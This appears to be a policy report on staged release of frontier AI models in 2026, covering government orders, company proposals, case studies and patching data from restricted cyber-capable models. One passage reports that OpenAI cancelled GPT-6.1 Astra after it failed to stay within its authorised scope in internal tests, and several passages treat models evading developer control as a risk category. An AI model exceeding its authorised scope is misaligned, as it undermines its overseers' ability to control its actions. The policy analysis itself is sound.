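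There are practical reasons for the exemption. Chinese companies would be unlikely to hand unreleased models to an American intelligence agency, and US officials can download the weights and test them once they are public. Open models have also typically been weaker than the best closed ones. But nobody can recall published weights if a test finds a danger, so from a safety point of view, the government has exempted the models for which a test before release matters most. This gap becomes more serious as open models improve. By August, the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, one of a wave of open systems that rivalled leading American products. According to The Straits Times, the exemption was a setback for Amodei, who wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

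Cairncross argued against turning the framework into regulation, saying that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted. This is a good argument against writing a list of cyber tests into law, but it has less force against a law that fixes the procedure and lets testers update the tests. De Mooy cites a precedent in export controls, where the government has long published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could then work out their obligations without seeing those methods.

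### Is it licensing in practice?

The order disclaims licensing, but critics say the government has created it anyway. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, makes this argument most fully. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and released it to the public only after the administration agreed. On this view, these steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else can have it, even though no single step amounts to a licence.

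The framework's design adds to the pressure to take part. The government helps choose the partners, which makes cooperation commercially valuable, and a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered, as hightechir explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards once most companies join, and that a company that stays out might face informal pressure or reputational damage. Industry executives told the *Journal* that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns after the release.

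Defenders of the voluntary framework can point first to the law. De Mooy says the government has no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. She also considers security reviews of frontier models "reasonable in principle", since governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. BGR calls the framework a workable starting point. The Congressional Research Service says it could help detect dangers earlier, but worries that it will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, a worry that makes sense only if they are free to do so.

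De Mooy's position overlaps with that of the Center for American Progress, since both want published standards, a stated legal basis and a way to appeal. De Mooy herself thinks developers have probably cooperated because resisting would be worse for them, and the Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The export controls are also weaker evidence about the framework than critics suggest. They rested on a separate legal power, and the Commerce Department used them seven weeks before officials completed the framework. They show that the government can take a model off the market with or without a framework, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer its model still has to consider that power. For the three companies most likely to be covered, participation is legally voluntary, but refusing would be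 a serious risk. The best evidence of whether participation is voluntary in practice would be what happened to a developer that declined the review and released a covered model anyway.

A formal licence might treat developers better than an informal system, which can impose most of the burdens of licensing without the protections. A licence would normally come with criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, whereas Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described the export-control letter to Anthropic as "standardless" and based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts.

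The lack of criteria matters for partners and rivals too. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access in August 2026 and found no published rules for choosing them. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving a model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to its Democratic counterpart, or letting one company release a model while holding back a competitor's. Its article gives no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out under a secret framework.

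The reviewers also have an interest in using the models themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. An agency might therefore want early access to a model for its own work, whether or not the model endangered the public. Publishing the reasons for each restriction would help others check whether it was imposed for safety.

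### OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's power to block

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would make evaluation compulsory, but CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, could only advise on a model's release. Judging by Khan's critique, the tests would cover cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and self-improving AI, a much broader scope than the executive order's.

CAISI's recommendations have no legal force, so a developer could ignore them and release a model that does badly as quickly as one that does well. Bad publicity might deter that, but only if CAISI could publish its findings. De Mooy mentions reports that, days after Trump signed the executive order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

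Anthropic's proposal of the same month would let the government stop a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Any model above a compute threshold would have to be tested for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency could run the tests, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests found unacceptable risks in any of these areas, the government could block or reverse the release, subject to protections against political favouritism.

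The company's accompanying framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, promises specific safeguards against misuse of this power and accepts that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. A draft bill that Politico obtained in October gives a better idea of what the safeguards might look like. As TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarises it, the process would have four steps:

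1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically assess the developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay them if this does not compromise their independence.
2. An evaluator that finds a model capable of catastrophic harm tells the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department presents the evidence to a federal judge in Washington.
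4. The judge decides whether to stop the release.

The harm must involve at least $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Automated AI research, which was among the four areas in June, is not a separate ground for blocking. No other federal body could suspend the model.

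Requiring a judge's decision seems designed to prevent a repeat of what happened to Anthropic in June, when officials shut down its models by letter. It would make arbitrary decisions much harder, because the department would have to produce evidence and the developer could presumably contest it. But a judge might lack the expertise to rule on disputed technical claims, some of them classified, and might have only days to do so before the launch. The judge could also only block the launch or allow it without restrictions. De Mooy's list of possible outcomes includes deployment to a limited group, which would suit a model with dangerous cyber abilities better than either of those.

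Each company's plan suits its own situation. OpenAI would keep the final say over its launches, and Anthropic would substitute a court procedure for the executive power that was used against it. Lawmakers therefore have reason to ask who gains from each detail, though not to reject either plan on those grounds.

### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's essay of 30 November set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He still wanted mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and now proposed blocking the training as well as the deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

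According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the essay also raises the possibility of a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. Unlike a staged release, this wait would restrict the developer's internal use of the model. Customers could in principle use a model for ordinary work before its developer could use it to build the next one. The wait would address automated AI research, which limits on outside customers do little to restrain.

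Amodei wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts that mandatory testing would change much on its own. He notes that the major developers already test their models before release, so the effect would depend on whether bad results had consequences. A power to block release would create a consequence if the law also specified which results would trigger it.

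On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a proposal for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. They want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building stronger systems. According to the Turkish news site Anews, the first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour, and perplexity would be one of the measures. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI's own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, which they cite as a reason for common standards.

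The post's proposal would apply earlier than staged release, because it concerns whether to build a model at all. It also depends on agreement between developers, and a company that expected to overtake its rivals would have a strong reason to stay out. The proposal doesn't replace the June blueprint, because a model within the agreed limits could still be very good at writing attack programs, and someone would have to decide who got it first.

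*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted stricter regulation. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and TechSpot reports that developers who broke the rules could go to prison for 20 years. Under such a ban, staged release would matter only for models below the prohibited level.

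### What Congress might do

The broadest draft in Congress is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which the Congressional Research Service still described as a discussion draft in July. According to De Mooy, it combines transparency requirements, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems, and uses a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The audits and security tests could provide much of the evidence for a conditional rule, but the compute threshold could serve only as a first filter.

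Other bills address parts of the problem. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address frontier risks and the government's power over models. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A time limit would suit a staging rule because officials would have to justify any restriction that outlasted it.

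Legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto what they pass. A mandatory review would probably also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts might well uphold a carefully limited approval system, but a law with vague criteria or no deadlines would be harder to defend.

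### State law, EU law and the White House accord

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law does not require developers to stage their releases or ask for permission. The state relies on companies to design suitable practices and disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach and notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

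Amodei groups New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 as transparency laws. Such laws require a developer to explain its precautions, so one that has publicly promised to stage the release of dangerous models would find it harder to abandon the promise quietly. But a company can write a modest framework for the regulator and keep a more ambitious one for itself. thezvi points out that Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

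The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. It doesn't require a partner stage or the European Commission's approval before release, but the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power is useful for hosted models, but it can't retrieve the weights of an open model.

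In September 2026 Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about the companies' internal controls and outside checks on them. It sets no waiting period before release. Amodei notes that the accord advocates steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to TechSpot it relies largely on companies policing themselves.

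The table compares the order with the main company proposals and the laws of California and the EU. "Cleared" here includes models outside a rule's scope.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Categories | Tester | Power to block | Time limit | Path for cleared models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Classified cyber benchmark | Cyber | Federal government | None in the order | Up to 30 days before partner release, none before general release | Straight to general release |
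| OpenAI, June 2026 | Among the most capable models | Cyber, weapons, loss of control, self-improving AI | CAISI | None | Developer may release once the deadline passes | Release after evaluation |
| Amodei's essays, June and November 2026 | Compute in June, capability thresholds added in November | Cyber, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research | Agency or licensed private body | Government, including over training in the November essay | Possible 60 to 90 days before a model helps build successors | Release after testing |
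| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Periodic evaluation of frontier developers | Cyber, biological weapons, loss of control | Registered private evaluators | Federal judge | 72 hours to report a danger | Release without going to court |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Agreed limits on capability | Ability to monitor the model comes first | Developers, using common measures | None, relies on developers' commitments | Until safeguards are sufficient | Development continues |
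| California's SB 53 | Compute, with extra duties for large developers | Catastrophic risks | Developer | None before release | None | Release with a published report |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Cyber, weapons, loss of control, manipulation under the Code | Developer, under Commission supervision | Commission can restrict or recall | None | Release with continuing duties |

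## What happened when companies staged releases in 2026?

Companies and officials decided each restricted release of 2026 separately because no binding rule existed. Anthropic was the first to restrict a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. OpenAI and Google later restricted models of their own, and the US government intervened twice in June. Three other events that year also kept models from the public, but they were not staged releases because they either took a model away from everyone or never let outsiders try it.

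### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic noticed early in training that Mythos Preview was likely to be very capable. The company feared damage to its own systems, so it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. It had never done such a review before. Internal use began on 24 February, according to the model's system card.

Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, gives several examples, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

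Anthropic therefore gave the model only to organisations that would use it for defence. These were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. The company committed up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

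Anthropic set no end date for restricted access to Mythos Preview and did not plan to make the model generally available, but it wanted to release equally strong models once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It would first try new safeguards on a weaker Opus model, where a failure would do less harm.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from its formal safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It concluded that the catastrophic risks it assessed under that policy remained low, and thought the risk from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The company was worried about the model's cyber ability, for which the policy had no threshold. A staging rule that copied Anthropic's thresholds could therefore have let Mythos Preview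 go straight to the public, as long as the safeguards against known biological and chemical weapons were good enough.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It had admitted or was about to admit roughly 200 organisations, but expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the strongest cyber tools.

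In the same post, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. Yet a week later, on 9 June, it published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the public and restricted forms of a new model. The post had also explained that it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards are deliberately broad, and Anthropic seems to have accepted less precision in order to release the model sooner.

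The public waited 63 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5. Amodei's figure of four months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*) counts from February, when Anthropic's staff began using the model. From 24 February to 9 June is 105 days, but some of that time would have passed without staging, because every developer tests a model internally before selling it. The 63 days are a better estimate of the delay staging added, though they exclude the weeks when partners were using the model before the announcement.

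The Mythos models themselves have stayed restricted. The latest version is available only to vetted security teams and life scientists, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse. In October the company moved the Glasswing partners into one of three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, which also covers future models. The restricted stage has become a permanent application process for people who want the full cyber functions.

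### OpenAI's specialised models

Also in April 2026, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.4-Cyber (R&D World gives the name as GPT-5.5-Cyber) and GPT-Rosalind. It does not seem to have set a date or a condition for opening either model to everyone, so these cases are closer to permanent restriction of a dangerous function than to a staged release. The restrictions caused little delay for ordinary customers, who could keep using OpenAI's general models for help with a letter or a spreadsheet.

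### GPT-5.6

OpenAI next restricted its general-purpose flagship, GPT-5.6, limiting it to a small group of partners on 26 June at the Trump administration's request. It released the model to the public 13 days later, on 9 July.

The government largely controlled both the restriction and its removal. It reportedly approved each customer individually, but it published no list of those it approved.

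Nobody published a finding that GPT-5.6 had crossed a threshold. It could not have crossed the one in the June executive order, because officials had until August to create the benchmark. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the extra tests before the launch found a danger that OpenAI then fixed, or found nothing while the public waited for officials to decide. Thirteen days is enough time for a useful cyber test but probably too short for partners to repair much software, so the delay makes more sense as a government review than as a head start for defenders.

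### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned the public about its next flagship, Astra, before launching it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cyber. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test its cyber abilities before deployment. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

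OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September. According to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report, a limited number of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT subscribers were to get it over the following days. OpenAI also planned to offer the model through its API and two cloud services, but it announced no date for free users.

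The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber tasks, such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists gradual access to a less restricted version, through a programme called Daybreak, so they could confirm flaws, analyse malicious software and develop ways to detect attacks. As with Fable and Mythos, most customers got the model quickly because OpenAI restricted its dangerous functions separately.

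This case has the clearest connection to a published threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards at the Critical level but does not mention staged release, so OpenAI decided how many organisations would get early access and for how long.

OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then. Free Press Journal reported that the company was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023.

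The staged period lasted only days, so most of the caution came earlier, when OpenAI paused work and strengthened its controls. It is hard to say how much those steps delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. It cited safety concerns and at first gave access only to the US government and vetted cybersecurity experts. Google's framework includes a cyber capability threshold, but press accounts of the launch do not show that Argon had crossed it.

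It is unclear whether or when the restriction on Argon ended. Google released other models of the same generation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on reactions to Amodei's November essay, counts four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. It doesn't name the other three, so Argon may be among them. At least one other Gemini 4 model, Carbon, had a published API price, so Google's customers could buy a new Gemini model that autumn even if Argon remained closed to them.

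### A suspension, a cancellation and a hold

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department's export-control order took both models offline. Both were already in use, and the vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else. A staged release would have let those defenders keep access while excluding unknown users.

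Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, and announced that the export controls had been lifted. Its list of announcements is undated, so it does not show how long the suspension lasted. The return of Mythos 5 resembled a staged release because a limited group got it back first, but the government restricted the model after its launch and published no test result explaining why.

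OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. It dropped a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back and said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Giving the model to vetted partners first would not have removed the danger, because a model that exceeds its instructions can do damage even when the user is trustworthy.

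The company still sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If the cancelled model would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra and received a different model from the one cancelled.

Anthropic's hold is harder to date, because Amodei disclosed in his essay of 30 November only that the company had "recently" paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes the hold as covering only some frontier models and lasting until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. The six-week delay in training Anthropic's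 next model is a separate measure, so the hold and the delay should not be added together.

Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, a date given by the newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker*. The hold must have started after that if it covered every new frontier model, but if it covered only some, Anthropic may already have been holding back another model by then. Either way, its customers still had a very strong model. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, an independent ranking of models, in the scores published with GPT-6.2's launch.

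*Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot check such a pause, because Anthropic decides both what it covers and when its safeguards are good enough. The newsletter does accept that Anthropic moved the training date, citing the company's October stock-market prospectus, which mentioned a training delay of more than a month and where a false statement would carry legal risk. The newsletter cites no such evidence for the release hold. No news report up to 3 December said that Anthropic had lifted the hold, so it appears to have still been in force then.

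### The dates compared

The table shows the number of days from the first public announcement of a restriction to general release, where both dates are known. The final row shows a release that OpenAI did not stage, for comparison.

| Model or event | Restriction began | What ended it | Days of delay | Who decided | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Public release of Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, on 9 June | 63 | Anthropic | Cyber abilities found in testing |
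| GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-Rosalind | April | No general release known | Open-ended | OpenAI | Access for approved security partners (GPT-5.4-Cyber), biosecurity (GPT-Rosalind) |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Public release on 9 July, with government approval | 13 | US government, by request | No finding published |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Wider release planned within days, advanced cyber functions still restricted | A few, exact date unclear | OpenAI | Critical cyber threshold |
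| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Unclear | Unclear | Google | Safety concerns |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (suspension) | 12 June | Government lifted the export controls | Unclear | US Commerce Department | Export controls |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (cancellation) | Reported 28 September | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | 17 to 47 after the planned month of release | OpenAI | Failure to stay within authorised scope (press report) |
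| Anthropic's hold | Before 30 November | No end reported by 3 December | Continuing | Anthropic | Misuse detection not yet good enough |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (not staged) | None | Public release on 17 November | 0 | OpenAI | Dangerous abilities, with safeguards in place |

The three delays with known dates became shorter during the year, from 63 days to 13 and then to a few. This is weak evidence of a trend, because there were so few delays and they had different causes. The figures also leave out any time a developer spent on safeguards before announcing a model, so a company could shorten its official restricted stage by doing the same work earlier, while the model was still secret.

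### What caused the delays

Only GPT-6 Astra's restrictions clearly followed a threshold that its developer had published in advance. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it saw in testing and explained its reasons in detail, but it had not written down beforehand what level of cyber ability would lead it to withhold a model. Google's decision on Argon may have followed its framework, but no published finding confirms this.

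The GPT-5.6 delay and the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both resulted from government discretion, and in both cases officials acted before they had finished their framework for reviewing models. Anthropic also used discretion with Mythos Preview, but customers could at least read what it was worried about and what kind of safeguards it was waiting for.

The reasons also changed over the year. In the spring, developers were mainly worried about strangers using a model's cyber abilities. By September, OpenAI was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved. Anthropic's later hold was again about human misuse, but it depended on whether the company could detect that misuse. Adding vetted partners would do little about Astra's behavior, but could be a good interim answer to Anthropic's concern. A rule that treated all three cases as the same kind of danger would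 restrict the wrong people in at least one of them.

### Did anyone skip the stages because a model was cleared?

No developer in these cases announced that a flagship model was below the threshold in every risk category and could therefore go straight to the public. Companies often release weaker models without stages, but they don't usually describe those releases as formally cleared.

GPT-6.2 is the closest example of a model being cleared for release because of its safeguards. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry. Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests.

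Even so, subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans and API customers could use both models on the day OpenAI announced them, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI also shared comments from early users, so some customers had tried the models before the launch. Developers often give a few customers early access to improve a product, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the public had to wait for a safety finding from this group.

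The two Astra launches show why crossing a capability threshold need not mean a long delay. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both reached the Critical level for cyber, but OpenAI staged the first release and gave paying customers the second model immediately. By November, OpenAI had already run a public model with cyber filters for about two months. It still reserved the less restricted functions for specialists and was working to expand Daybreak when GPT-6.2 came out, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

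In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 but continued to limit Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations, even though Mythos 5.1 no longer had the greater cyber ability on Anthropic's tests. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. On rediscovering known software flaws, it scored 81.3%, compared with 78.3%. Mythos 5.1's users differed in that Anthropic had checked who they were before relaxing the safeguards.

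## What does the restricted stage achieve?

A restricted stage can reduce the danger of a new model in three ways. Defenders can repair weaknesses before attackers have the model, the developer can learn from real use on a small scale, and institutions such as banks, hospitals and regulators can prepare. The best evidence so far comes from Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic published figures on the flaws it and its partners found, and outsiders have checked some of them.

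### Why a head start suits cybersecurity

When someone finds a flaw in a program, the developer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Attacks that use the flaw then fail on every machine that has the patch. Finding the flaw is also part of the repair, because it shows the developer which code to change.

Researchers who know how a pathogen is made would still have to develop a vaccine, test it in people, manufacture it and distribute it to millions. They could not do this in advance for every pathogen a model might help create. Disease monitoring and better ventilation protect against many pathogens at once, but governments need years to put them in place. If a defence took three years, a 75-day restricted stage would cover about 7% of that time.

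### What Anthropic and its partners found

Anthropic reported on 22 May that most of the roughly 50 early partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's figure is especially useful because it counts repairs. Anthropic did not report how many of the partners' combined total of more than 10,000 serious flaws had been fixed.

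Records are better for open-source software, which Anthropic itself scanned. Claude models first flag possible flaws. Security firms hired by Anthropic then try to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers write a patch, which users then have to install.

The table shows how far the flaws had got through this process on two dates. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that copied them from the dashboard on Anthropic's website. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). They include flaws found by other Claude models, so Mythos Preview did not find all of them.

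| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, the security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Their review provides some check on the model's claims, although Anthropic paid for it. The confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported and some that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this review and warns that some may be false alarms.

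In May, Anthropic said that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably leaves out bugs that were still unpatched, because only 12% of reported flaws had a known patch by November. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But maintainers were short of time, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

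Companies whose own programmers repair their code can move much faster than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of a product called Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Volunteers working from the restricted model's reports patched fewer in months. Access to the strongest model was therefore not the main limit on repairs.

### What outsiders could confirm

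Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, has followed the project since April. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he had traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic by November. That was about 0.5% of the entries published in 2026. His count probably misses many flaws that partners found in their own products and did not credit to Anthropic.

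As far as VulnCheck could tell, attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws. Garrity takes this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings about the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had patched the flaws in time, so one can't tell from it whether the restricted stage prevented attacks.

Garrity also found that Anthropic had marked only 15 more flaws as fixed in its public ledger between September and November, for a total of 217. On Anthropic's separate dashboard, the number of patches rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. It is unclear why the two records differ so much, and anyone who cites either number should say which record it comes from.

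Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is harder to dismiss. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. The partners' total of 10,000 serious flaws could be similarly inflated if it relied on the model's own ratings.

Some reports were wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes how Anthropic sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a common tool for transferring data. Of the 34 he had analysed by 6 November, 19 were not security flaws and 6 were real but minor.

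Epoch AI also found a spike in software flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations, including the Glasswing partners Apple, Google and Microsoft. It thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the increase, but its figures can't separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of other tools.

The restricted stage led to at least several hundred repairs in open-source projects and Firefox. Nobody outside the partner companies knows the full number, and no one has measured how many attacks the repairs prevented.

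### The government clearinghouse

The Treasury-led clearinghouse ordered by Executive Order 14409 opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but did not say how many it had received, confirmed or helped to patch. No such figures appear to have followed.

Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but can't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Treasury and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later added a system that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026), which could help overworked maintainers. The experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep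 skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle might help organisations decide what to patch first.

Without counts, a regulator could not use Gold Eagle to decide when a restricted stage should end. The regulator would need to know at least how many of the worst flaws had patches and how many important systems had installed them.

### Why each extra month adds less

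As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 systems have a flaw that a new model could exploit, that a patch is available, and that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days. They patch 500 systems in the first 30-day period, 250 in the second and 125 in the third, which leaves 125 exposed after 90 days. Each further 30-day period adds half as much protection as the one before.

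The harm from making the public wait does not shrink in the same way. If people considered a month's delay as bad as leaving 200 systems exposed, the first two months would be justified and the third would not.

Real owners may patch much more slowly. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) of 15 November cites a finding by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that 45% of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. If 45% of systems were likewise still unpatched after three months, and owners patched at a steady rate, the number still exposed would halve about every 78 days. The table compares that rate with the invented one.

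| Length of restricted stage | Exposed, halving every 30 days | Exposed, halving every 78 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 77% |
| 60 days | 25% | 59% |
| 90 days | 12.5% | 45% |

At the slower rate, the third month protects about 14% of all the systems, slightly more than the 12.5% it protects at the faster rate. Slow patching is therefore a reason for a longer stage, but it also means that the stage protects fewer systems in the same time. Helping owners install patches faster could protect more systems than extending the stage by another month.

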